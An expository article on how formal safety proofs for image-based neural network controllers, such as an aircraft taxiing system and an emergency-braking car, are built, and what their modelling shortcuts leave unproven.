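# Modelling shortcuts in closed-loop safety proofs for image-based controllers, and what they leave unproven

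## How a closed-loop proof for a camera-driven vehicle is built

An image-based controller steers or brakes a vehicle using camera images processed at least partly by a neural network. Lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control in today's cars work in much this way, and researchers have built experimental controllers that taxi and land aircraft and fly drones. They have also published mathematical proofs that some of these systems stay safe, for instance that an aircraft never rolls off the runway. The proofs concern simplified models of the vehicle, its camera and its surroundings, so how much an engineer can conclude about the real vehicle depends on the simplifications.

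The usual alternative to proof is testing. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a small network to keep a simulated Cessna on the centre line of a taxiway and ran it 400 times, under four cloud conditions. Twenty seconds into each run, the aircraft was at most about a metre off the line. They then searched for, and found, small disturbances to the images that sent the same aircraft off the taxiway. As Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) point out in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, simulation can find faults, but nobody can run every possible scenario, so passing every test gives no formal guarantee. A proof can cover infinitely many scenarios at once, but somebody must first describe those scenarios mathematically, which is the hard part when the system includes a camera.

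### The loop and its missing equation

The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a camera-driven vehicle into four parts. A camera takes a picture of the scene. A perception network turns the picture into an estimate of where the vehicle is. A control law, sometimes just a one-line formula, turns the estimate into a command such as a steering angle. The vehicle then moves according to its dynamics, the physical rules that link commands to motion, and the camera captures a slightly different scene. This cycle is the closed loop, and the time between successive controller decisions is the control period. The model describes the vehicle by its state, a short list of numbers such as its sideways offset from the centre line and its heading error.

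Checking the network one image at a time does not show whether the vehicle is safe. If the network misjudges the offset by half a metre, the aircraft turns slightly too much or too little and takes its next picture from a different position, where the network may be more or less accurate. Over twenty cycles, small errors can cancel out or add up and carry the aircraft onto the grass.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

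x(k+1) = D( x(k), C( P( x(k), e(k) ) ) )

where x(k) is the state at step k and e(k) stands for everything in the surroundings that affects the picture. P is the camera, C the controller (network and control law together) and D the dynamics. Engineers have good equations for D. C is a computer program, so its function is available exactly, however large the network. Nobody has an equation for P.

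P is hard to model for two reasons. First, the image depends on far more than the state. An aircraft two metres left of the centre line has the same state at noon and at dusk, beside fresh paint and beside skid marks, but the camera records a different image each time. Second, even with the surroundings fixed, the brightness of each pixel depends on the shape, material and lighting of whatever is in front of the lens. Cai and colleagues give the example of a requirement that begins "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". A driver understands the phrase, but no one can say which arrays of pixels it covers. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, a study of automated landing, called the lack of mathematical models linking the aircraft to its camera image a central challenge. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic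 Safety Guarantees*, still treat the equations of motion as known and the map from state to image as unknown.

### A stand-in for the camera

Researchers get around this by replacing P with a perception surrogate, a mathematical model of the camera and scene that maps a state to one or more images. Some derive the surrogate from the geometry of a lens and a runway. Others train a neural network to generate the images, and both example systems below use this kind.

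The surrogate network takes extra inputs, called latent variables, that let it produce different images for the same state. Without them, it would produce exactly one image for each state and leave out all the variation in the surroundings. In the formula, the latent variables z(k) replace the surroundings e(k). They usually have no physical meaning, so increasing one might darken the runway edge, shift a marking, or do a little of both.

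The surrogate replaces an unanswerable question about the world with an exact question about a formula. The question is whether the modelled vehicle stays safe from every starting state under consideration, for every value of the latent variables within stated limits.

### Reachable sets and cells

A verifier (the program that carries out the proof) works with sets of states. It starts from the initial set, which contains the starting states the proof is meant to cover. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the modelled system can be in at that time, from any allowed start and with any allowed sequence of latent values. The horizon is the length of time the proof covers. If no reachable set up to the horizon touches the unsafe region, such as the ground beyond the runway edge, the modelled system is safe for that long.

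Verifiers can rarely compute a reachable set exactly. Althoff and colleagues note that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set misses the unsafe region, so does the true reachable set, and the modelled vehicle is safe. If it overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the modelled vehicle never reaches.

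The proofs discussed here also divide the state space into a grid of cells, and the verifier analyses all the states in a cell together. It marks a cell safe if it can prove that no starting state in the cell leads to harm, unsafe if it finds one that does, and inconclusive if it can do neither.

### Aircraft taxiing

The first example is TaxiNet, a system developed by Boeing. A network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A handwritten control law then steers the aircraft, as Fremont and colleagues (2020) describe in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Julian and colleagues built a much smaller version in X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator, and that version has become a standard test problem for verifiers.

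The camera delivers one colour image per second, 200 by 360 pixels. A fixed procedure crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey and divides it into 128 square blocks. It then averages the 16 brightest pixels in each block, which produces an 8-by-16 grid of grey values that shows little beyond the bright lines of the taxiway. Finally, it shifts all the values so that their average is 0.5, which helps the network work under changing lighting. The network has only 32 ReLU units (a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero). Julian and colleagues kept it this small partly so that a verification tool could handle it.

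The state consists of the sideways offset p and the heading error θ. Every Δt = 0.05 seconds the model updates them:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The speed v is 5 metres per second and the distance L between front and back wheels is 5 metres. The steering angle φ comes from the control law

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

with the network's estimates in place of the true p and θ. The control law takes metres and degrees. The controller computes a new φ once per second and holds it in between, so twenty updates of the motion share one steering angle.

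Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off the centre line and pointing straight ahead, and its network estimates perfectly. The control law gives φ = −3.7°. Over the next second the nose swings about 3.7° towards the centre, and the aircraft moves roughly 15 centimetres closer to the line. At the next image the offset still calls for a turn inwards, but the heading term now partly offsets this, and φ shrinks in magnitude to about −2°. The aircraft returns to the line over many seconds without overshooting sharply. The proof has to show that the aircraft still behaves roughly like this under every estimation error that the surrogate's images can cause.

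### The taxiing proof, step by step

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They first trained an image generator as part of a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator takes a state and two random numbers, called latent variables, and produces an image. The second network, the discriminator, takes an image and its state and learns to tell whether the image came from the simulator or the generator. Training continues until the generator's images resemble the simulator's at the same state. The training data were 10,000 of the reduced 8-by-16 images, each paired with its offset and heading. The latent variables account for variation between images at the same state, such as the difference between two places along the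 runway.

This generator was too complicated for the verification tools, so Katz and colleagues trained a second, simpler network to reproduce its output and used that network in the proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the simpler network has about 232,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 2.76 million for a retrained copy of the original design.

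The next step was to join the generator to the controller. The generator outputs 128 pixel values and the perception network takes 128 pixel values as input, so the two can be connected to form a single network. Its inputs are four numbers, p, θ and the two latent variables, and its outputs are the estimates from which the control law computes φ. This connection is the central idea of the method, because a verifier can search a four-dimensional box thoroughly but could do little with the set of all possible 128-pixel pictures, most of which look nothing like a runway. The joined network is still among the test problems in the *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a contest between verification tools.

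Katz and colleagues then divided the state space into 128 × 128 cells, 16,384 in all. The grid runs from −11 to 11 metres and from −30° to 30°, so each cell is about 17 centimetres wide and just under half a degree high. For every cell, a verification tool computed lower and upper bounds on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every latent value between −0.8 and 0.8. Given a box of inputs and a proposed limit on the output, such a tool can return either a proof that the output never exceeds the limit or an input for which it does.

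The remaining step is to propagate the cells. The verifier applies the equations of motion to the range of states in a cell and the range of steering angles, which gives a box that contains every possible next state. Every cell that this box overlaps counts as a successor. The verifier starts with the cells that cover the initial set, collects all their successors, then the successors of those, and so on. At each stage the collected cells over-approximate the reachable set.

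The extra states enter at two points, both of which Cai and colleagues analysed. The first is the calculation of the box. In a cell that runs from 5 to 5.17 metres and from 0° to 0.47°, again assuming perfect estimates, a larger heading error always brings a stronger correction, so after one second the possible headings span only about 0.4°. The method does not use this link. It combines the largest heading error in the cell with the weakest correction found anywhere in the cell, which gives a span of about 0.8°. The second is the rounding up to whole cells, which is repeated at every step. For one starting cell, Cai and colleagues counted 18 successors with the method of Katz and colleagues, and 13 when their own calculation preserved the link between state and steering.

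### What Katz and colleagues proved

They reported two results. One is that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway, meaning that p stays within 10 metres on either side. This assumes the aircraft starts with some room to turn, because an aircraft that starts exactly at the edge, pointing outwards, will be over it at the next update whatever the controller does.

The other property is that the controller brings the aircraft towards the centre line. The analysis covers all starts within 10 metres of the line and 10° of straight ahead. The computed reachable set shrinks over time and stops changing after 16 seconds. From then on, all successors of the cells in the set lie within it, so the set is invariant. A state inside it stays inside indefinitely, so the result holds beyond the time span computed.

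Cai and colleagues repeated the calculation with the same grid and initial set, but their version of the method settled after 22 seconds rather than 16. They do not explain the difference, and both calculations end with the aircraft near the centre line. Their final set contained 661 cells, while their own tighter method, which analyses two control periods at a time, needed only 240. Nearly two thirds of the larger set therefore consisted of cells that the modelled aircraft never visits once it has settled. The extra cells did no harm here because the runway edge was far away. But when Cai and colleagues substituted a controller that returned the aircraft to the centre more slowly, the older method could no longer show that the aircraft stayed on the runway, while theirs could. However, the two-period analysis took almost 4,000 machine-hours on this small system.

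Katz and colleagues note that the guarantees in both results hold only for images their generator can produce, and they report a recall measure of how much of the range of plausible images it covers. The simulator approximates a runway, the first generator approximates the simulator, and the network in the proof approximates the first generator. The bounds on the steering angle may not hold for a real camera image that this last network cannot produce.

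### Emergency braking

The second example, which Cai and colleagues introduced as a verification problem, is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and the equations are simpler than those of the aircraft:

d ← d − vΔt

v ← v − aΔt

The 32-by-32-pixel images come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in a grey and a colour version. The controller decides 20 times per second, so Δt, again 0.05 seconds, now equals the control period. One network uses the image to estimate the distance. A second network, trained by trial and error in simulation, combines this estimate with the car's speed and issues a braking command u between 0 and 1. The controller receives the true speed rather than an estimate from the image.

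Akinwande and colleagues took the deceleration from the released model as a = 2.53 + 5.40u, in metres per second squared. Cai and colleagues print constants about 600 times smaller, evidently in different units. In both versions, the modelled car slows down even when the controller does not brake (u = 0). At full braking (u = 1), it decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared and needs about 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (72 km/h). No controller can stop the car in time if it starts at that speed 10 metres from the obstacle, so an unsafe cell in this example does not necessarily mean the network is bad.

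The surrogate generates an image from the distance and four latent variables, each of which lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and can take a new value at every step. The grid has 100 × 100 cells and covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. Because the equations of motion contain only sums and multiples, Cai and colleagues could add them to the joined network as another layer and get the next state directly from the verifier. They also chained up to three steps of the loop into one large network, so that they rounded to whole cells less often. Many cells still remained inconclusive until Akinwande and colleagues settled all of them for the grey version in 2026.

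Researchers commonly take five shortcuts in these proofs. They describe the vehicle's motion with two or three numbers. They represent only one kind of weather and one time of day. They leave out noise in the camera and other sensors. They assume that commands take effect immediately and at perfectly regular intervals. They prove safety only for a limited set of starting states.

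## When a proof about a model holds for the real system

Whether these shortcuts matter depends on what must be true for a proof about a model to carry over to the vehicle. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed a decade of research on cyber-physical systems (machines in which computers control physical processes) and defined three terms for the purpose. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, such as "the modelled aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line". Researchers establish it by mathematics or computation, without reference to any particular aircraft. An operational guarantee is a claim about a real system in its real surroundings, and some possible observation must be able to refute it. An assumption is a condition that ties a model to a system and its surroundings, and it can be true of one pairing and false of another.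 Li and colleagues connect the three in one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ and the assumptions A hold, the real system satisfies the operational guarantee G. One of these assumptions is that what a vehicle observes in use follows the same statistical distribution as the data used to train its networks.

The formula leaves open what A has to contain. For a closed loop with a camera, five premises are enough.

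### The transfer argument

The model leaves out most facts about the vehicle, but the variables it keeps have definite values on the real vehicle too. Write s(k) for those real values at step k, and R(k) for the reachable set that the verifier computed for that step. The premises are:

- Start: the real starting state s(0) lies in the initial set.
- Image: at every step, the action that the controller takes on the real image is among the actions it takes on the surrogate's images for the state s(k).
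- Motion: the real next state lies in the set of next states that the model gives for that state and that action.
- Timing: each action takes effect, and stops taking effect, at the times written into the model.
- Harm: the modelled unsafe set contains every state in which the real harm can occur.

The proof shows by induction that s(k) lies in R(k) at every step up to the horizon. By Start, s(0) lies in R(0). If s(k) lies in R(k), then by Image the controller's real action is one that the verifier included for that state. By Timing, this action alone moves the vehicle until the next step. By Motion, the vehicle then reaches a state that the modelled vehicle could also have reached. R(k+1) contains all such states, so s(k+1) lies in R(k+1). The verifier has shown that no R(k) touches the unsafe set, so the real vehicle never enters it, and by Harm the real harm never occurs.

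The image condition only requires the surrogate to reproduce the controller's actions, not the pictures it sees. If a bird sits on the taxiway and no surrogate image contains a bird, the argument still holds as long as some surrogate image at the same state produces the same steering angle.

The premise that the model covers the real aircraft's motion fails at the first step if read literally, because the taxiing equations give exactly one next state for each state and steering angle, and no real aircraft arrives at exactly that state. An engineer can repair the premise by adding a bounded error to the equations, so that the possible next states form a small region, or can try to show that the proof has enough margin to tolerate the difference between the equations and the real motion.

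A model's unsafe set can easily leave out real harms. In the taxiing model, p gives the position of a single point on the aircraft. If the wheels are w metres to either side of that point, keeping p within 10 metres of the centre line keeps them on the pavement only where the pavement extends at least 10 + w metres from the line. The unsafe set also leaves out collisions with baggage carts.

Other fields use the same step-by-step reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes an account in which a physical machine implements a specification when every physical state corresponds to a specified state and every physical transition to a specified transition. ModelPlex, a method that *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in a case study on self-driving cars, applies the idea while a system is running. A monitor checks whether the verified model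 could have produced the latest measured state from an earlier one. If so, the safety proof also applies to the latest state.

### When a premise fails

Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres from the centre line and pointing straight ahead, and that the surrogate's images for this state all lead to steering angles between −4.5° and −3°. The sun then glares off wet pavement, and the network estimates an offset of only 2 metres. The control law gives φ = −0.74 × 2, or about −1.5°. One second later the nose points about 1.5° towards the line, while the modelled aircraft would have turned by at least 3°. If the proof followed only this starting state, the real aircraft has left the reachable set. The induction cannot continue, because its next step requires s(k) to lie in R(k).

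The aircraft in this example is still turning towards the line, only more gently. Its safety is unproven, but nothing suggests that it is unsafe. If the network had placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, the induction would have stopped in the same way, but the aircraft would have steered away from it. We cannot tell from a failed premise alone which of these has happened, so the failure removes a reason for confidence but is not evidence of danger.

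If a proof covers a large initial set, its guarantee can apply again after such a lapse. After the glare, the aircraft is still well inside the initial set that Katz and colleagues used. If all the premises hold from then on, its current state can serve as a new start, and the guarantee that it approaches the line applies again. If the glare lasts for a minute, there is no valid new start until it ends.

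When Start fails, the induction never begins. When Harm fails, it runs to the end without a fault and establishes something other than safety.

The premises are sufficient, but a system can be safe under weaker conditions, and engineers who model robots often aim for one called reachset conformance. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step, its reachable set contains that of the real system. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is sufficient because a system that stays inside the modelled set cannot enter a region that the set does not overlap. It is necessary because, if the real system could reach even one state outside the set, "the system avoids this state" would be true of the model and false of the system. Start, Image, Motion and Timing together imply reachset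 conformance, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a dazzled controller might steer harder than it does on any surrogate image and still leave the aircraft inside the next reachable set.

Some properties need a closer match than reachset conformance, which *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks as the loosest of three relations. Trace conformance requires the model to contain every complete history of the system's outputs. Claims about the order of events, such as "an aircraft that drifts right of the line later returns to it", need trace conformance because separate reachable sets for each moment do not record which later positions follow which earlier ones. Simulation conformance, the strictest, also matches the internal states along each history. The stricter relations are harder to achieve for robots with arbitrary disturbances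 and sensor noise, which is why *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses reachset conformance.

No engineer can compute the reachable set of a real machine. In practice, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges, people compare the model with a finite number of measurements, which checks conformance on those samples but does not prove it in general. The five premises have the same limitation, but an engineer can examine them one at a time. Each modelling shortcut puts only some of them in doubt.

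### Conservative and optimistic shortcuts

A conservative shortcut adds behaviour to the model that the real system never shows. This may prevent the verifier from finding a proof, but it cannot make a dangerous system look safe. An optimistic shortcut can, because it omits behaviour that the real system can show.

The latent variables provide an example of each. In the taxiing proof, they can take new values at every step. Suppose some values darken the edge of the taxiway. On a real taxiway a dark edge usually stays dark for several seconds, but the modelled edge can flicker between dark and bright from one image to the next. This is conservative, because the modelled histories include all the steady ones, so a proof that covers every modelled history covers those too.

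In the braking example, each latent variable stays between −0.01 and 0.01. The same generator would produce other images from larger values, but the proof does not cover them. Image fails if a real image makes the controller brake as weakly as it would on one of these excluded images, and more weakly than on any included one. The narrow range is therefore optimistic unless someone shows that its images produce every braking command that real images can cause. Cai and colleagues list wider ranges as an extension that needs more scalable verification tools, so the computation required is at least part of the reason to keep the ranges narrow.

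Caution in one part of a model does not automatically make up for optimism in another. Suppose the model leaves out a crosswind that pushes the aircraft 5 centimetres sideways per second. Rounding outwards to whole cells adds up to 17 centimetres of slack to the aircraft's sideways position, but it adds none where a computed box already ends on a cell boundary. There, 5 centimetres are enough to put the real aircraft outside the set. The engineer has to add the crosswind to the equations of motion and run the proof again. Researchers who build reachset-conformant models of robots systematically add uncertainty to the model until its reachable sets enclose all their measurements.

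### Soundness and coverage

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. Coverage is the extent to which the model includes what the real system does. If the model leaves out darkness, a sound verifier's proof is correct only for daytime, and improving the verifier will not extend the proof to night. Engineers often treat soundness and coverage as separate tasks. In *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, verification establishes a property under stated conditions, and validation compares those conditions with the ones in an experiment.

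Even the controller, the one part of the loop whose function engineers know in full, can differ from its model. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but the computer in the vehicle rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrated efficient ways to find cases where two verifiers were wrong for this reason. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested.

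An attacker has to design such a network, so the result matters more for networks from an untrusted supplier than for a research network with 32 units. Still, the controller in the proof is an idealised version of the one in the vehicle, and Image has to cover the difference.

### The dispute over program proofs

Philosophers and computer scientists debated the value of conditional proofs decades before anyone tried to verify a camera-driven vehicle. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used the incident to argue that a proof would not have helped, because the program did what its model required and the model did not include the moon. Smith argued that formal methods deal with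 the relationship between a program and a model, and that nobody has a theory of the relationship between the model and the world, where systems often fail. Because a proof shows only that two descriptions agree, Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

Smith's other example is a program that must split a number C into factors A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves it correct, enters 14 and gets back 1 and 14. The program meets its specification, but the specification left out something its author wanted. In the transfer argument, the moon example is a failure of Image, with radar in place of a camera, and the factoring program is a failure of Harm.

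Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures, but that deduction cannot guarantee how a program will perform on a machine, because a running program is part of a chain of physical causes. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called this an attack on a straw man, because their field did not aim at absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied in the same issue that no method that applies to causal systems is conclusive. He denied having called verification useless, but maintained that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it guarantees performance.

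Fetzer criticized C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, for writing that one can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted the same sentence, and the mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that the quotation omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment", which make the claim conditional. Barwise answered that those words were themselves ambiguous, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

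Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, makes the most general version of the sceptical argument, that any definitive statement about a system, including that it is safe, is really a statement about a model. Lee does not dismiss such statements. They apply to the real system to the extent that the model is faithful, which is always a matter of degree. Modern chips perform the same logical function billions of times per second for years without a mistake, so a theorem about a circuit's logic is a very reliable guide to how the physical chip behaves. A learned image generator represents a runway much less faithfully, so a proof that relies on one is a less reliable guide to the real system.

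Defenders of proof can grant all of this and still have a strong case. Barwise observed that every application of mathematics to the physical world depends on how well the model fits, and that people still rely on such results with good reason. Testing, the alternative, also leaves a gap. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that an experienced driver can take a car for a short drive and predict how it will handle a steep hill. A computer system is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The taxiing network came close to this, since it did well in test runs but failed on slightly altered images. A proof covers all of the infinitely many cases in its model. Smith also conceded that trying to construct a proof typically forces people to spell out their model and often uncovers mistakes.

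Cai and colleagues write that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but that it allows a kind of analysis that simulations and tests do not.

Both camps accept that the proof is conditional, but they disagree about how often its premises fail and how well anyone can check them. The sceptics have the stronger case on how often the premises fail for camera-driven vehicles. Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which also depends on a model of its surroundings, and he thought the surroundings were much the harder part to model. In a camera-driven vehicle, the surroundings affect the control loop through every image. The best record of verified software comes from proving programs correct, which is the easier problem. Even there, Paulson reports that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel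 with a full proof of its functions, still test the code whose correctness is assumed in the proof, the kernel's speed and timing, and how it works with other software.

A proof makes the checking easier because the engineer only has to examine single steps, rather than how errors build up over whole journeys. To check Image, for instance, the engineer can photograph a runway from thousands of known positions and compute the controller's response to each photograph, without completing a run. But the photographs are only a sample, so the operational guarantee can be no more certain than the conclusion the engineer draws from them.

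### Which assumptions researchers write down

If proofs are valuable partly because they expose their assumptions, it matters whether researchers state them. Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, with 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (methods that monitor a system while it operates). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They searched for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume", and left out assumptions too vague to be false. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they developed as they read. Two people coded a sample of 10 to 20% to check consistency.

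Because an assumption could have several tags, the shares refer to 637 uses of a tag:

| Kind of assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling (how researchers simplify the system, and how far the model is valid) | 53.8% |
| External constraints (surroundings, people, faults, outside tools) | 19.0% |
| Physical (dynamics, actuators, starting states, timing) | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

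Sensing and perception account for about 54 of the 637 tags. Many cyber-physical systems have no camera, so a low share is not a defect in itself. It matters more that perception assumptions made up a smaller part of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or whether a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers often leave the link between perception and safety unstated.

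Li and colleagues name several of the count's weaknesses. Coders may have put assumptions about perception under the broad tag for abstraction. The search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over papers on perception. Authors may also have known about an assumption and left it out for lack of space. The figures therefore describe what researchers publish, and engineers may check much more in practice. The tags also reflect what the coders found to label. Several correspond closely to Start, Image, Motion and Timing, but none is specific to the condition that the modelled unsafe set covers the real harms.

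In one of the surveyed papers, Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay proved safety for controllers that sometimes lose measurements, provided the losses follow a stated pattern, such as at most k missing measurements in any window of m. This assumption about sensing is precise enough for an engineer to check against a vehicle's log files.

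## Two- and three-variable models of vehicle motion

The taxiing proof describes an aircraft by its offset and heading, and the braking proof describes a car by its distance and speed. Real vehicles also skid, lean, dip on their suspension and drift in the wind. Leaving out these effects puts the motion premise in doubt, because the real next state may not be among those the model gives. When the camera is mounted on the vehicle, the image premise is also in doubt, because leaning or dipping changes the images.

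### Kinematic and dynamic models

A kinematic model describes motion using geometry alone. The usual one for road vehicles is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that each wheel rolls in the direction it points. Speed, steering angle and wheelbase determine how fast the vehicle turns. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) explains that such a model includes neither the vehicle's mass nor the forces on its tyres, so it is valid only while the tyres' slip angles are zero. A tyre's slip angle is the angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves. The taxiing equations are a kinematic model.

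A dynamic model calculates motion from forces. A rolling tyre pushes sideways only if it slips slightly. When the front wheels turn, slip builds up and produces a sideways force, which has to overcome the vehicle's inertia before the vehicle turns. The rate of turn and the sideways speed therefore become state variables. *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (2023) gives a kinematic model with four state variables for a camera-driven racing car, and a dynamic model with six for high speeds.

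The dynamic model also explains why the kinematic one works at low speed. For a car with identical front and rear halves, its equation for the rate of turn ω comes down to

dω/dt = (vδ/L − ω) / T, where T = Iv / (4l²C)

The steering angle δ is small and in radians, L is the wheelbase and l is half of it, I is the car's rotational inertia, and C is the sideways force that one tyre produces per radian of slip. The term vδ/L is the kinematic model's rate of turn. The dynamic model's rate approaches this value with a lag of about T, which is proportional to speed. With plausible values for a passenger car (I = 2,500 kg m², l = 1.4 m, C = 80,000 newtons per radian), the lag is 0.02 seconds at 5 metres per second and 0.12 seconds at 30.

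This equation still treats the sideways force as proportional to slip, whereas real tyres lose their grip at some point. According to *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018), the kinematic model is valid while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. This limit comes from comparing the steering angles that the kinematic model and a much more detailed model need to follow the same curves. Such limits are rough. For one common dynamic model, *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) found a limit of 0.4g in one publication and 0.2g in another.

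The taxiing aircraft stays well within the limit of 0.5μg on most surfaces. At the worst start in the initial set, 10 metres off the line and pointing 10° away from it, the control law gives a steering angle of about 12°. At 5 metres per second, this produces a sideways acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared, which is below the limit if μ is above 0.21. Dry and wet pavement normally meet this condition, but ice, with a μ of around 0.1, does not. The limit was derived for cars, so it is only a guide for aircraft.

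### What the taxiing and braking equations leave out

The taxiing model holds the aircraft's speed at 5 metres per second. It omits tyre slip, slope, wind and the aircraft's position along the runway.

Leaving out position along the runway does not affect the modelled motion, because the aircraft turns and drifts the same way at every point of a uniform runway. Katz and colleagues used the latent variables to account for the effect of position on the camera image. Assuming constant speed is a bolder simplification, because the sideways speed, v sin θ, is proportional to v. An aircraft that taxis at 6 metres per second instead of 5 drifts a fifth faster at the same heading and can leave the cells that the verifier followed.

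Akinwande and colleagues use a general equation for camera-driven systems that includes a disturbance, which can change the state at every step. They set this disturbance to zero for both taxiing and braking, so neither model accounts for even a light gust.

A rough calculation suggests that wind would do little harm to the taxiing aircraft. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes it sideways at 5 centimetres per second and the network estimates perfectly. The aircraft settles 34 centimetres off the centre line, pointing 0.57° into the wind. That heading cancels the drift, and at that distance the offset term in the control law cancels the heading term. A wind that would instead turn the nose by half a degree per second if uncorrected would hold the aircraft 68 centimetres off the line. The runway edge is 10 metres away, so leaving wind out of the model invalidates the proof as written, but probably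 not its conclusion.

The braking model allows full braking of 7.93 metres per second squared. Tyres cannot slow a car faster than μg, so this requires a μ of at least 0.81, which is typical of a dry road. On a wet road with a μ of 0.5, the limit is 4.9 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 25 metres to 41. In the model, a car at this speed can stop for an obstacle 30 metres away, but on the wet road no controller could prevent the collision. Akinwande and colleagues count weather among the conditions that change the camera image, but their equations leave out the effect of rain on braking.

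### How a missing variable changes the picture

Neither model includes the vehicle's pitch (nose up or down), its roll (leaning to one side) or the height of its camera. These affect the motion somewhat, but they can affect the image much more.

A pinhole camera, the simplest geometric model of a camera, shows how this works. On a flat road, a level camera at height h shows the point where an obstacle meets the road at

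y = f·h / d

pixels below the horizon, where d is the distance to the obstacle and f is the focal length in pixels. With h = 1.4 metres and f = 1,000, an obstacle 20 metres away meets the road 70 pixels below the horizon.

The car now brakes, and its weight shifts towards the front wheels, an effect called load transfer. The front springs compress and the nose dips by one degree. Everything in the picture, including the horizon, moves up by f tan 1°, or about 17 pixels. A program that measures from the horizon's usual row now places the obstacle only about 53 pixels below it and calculates a distance of almost 27 metres, which is a third too far. The error increases steeply with distance, from about 1.4 metres for an obstacle 10 metres away to 40 metres for one 40 metres away.

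Shrinking the picture does not help, because it also shrinks the differences that indicate distance. Reducing an image from 1,000 pixels high to the 32 pixels of the braking example cuts the shift to about half a pixel, but it cuts the difference between an obstacle at 20 metres and one at 27 metres to about half a pixel too.

Braking lowers the vehicle's nose, which makes the obstacle look farther away to the camera. This error is dangerous because the controller may ease off the brakes in response. The nose then rises, the distance estimate improves and the controller brakes again. A model that contains only distance and speed cannot reproduce this cycle.

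The effect of camera pitch on the braking commands depends on which image features the network has learned to use. If it estimates distance from the apparent width of the car ahead, one degree of pitch would hardly change the estimate. An engineer can test this by tilting the camera in a simulator and checking whether the braking commands stay within the range that the proof covers.

The surrogates in the braking example cannot be relied on to cover variation in pitch. The original generator's latent variables are unlabelled, so nobody can say whether they cover it. Akinwande and colleagues trained their replacement generator for the colour images on pictures recorded during braking runs. If the simulated car dipped in those runs, the replacement could learn the average dip for each state, but it could not vary the dip within a state because its only latent variable is the height of the sun.

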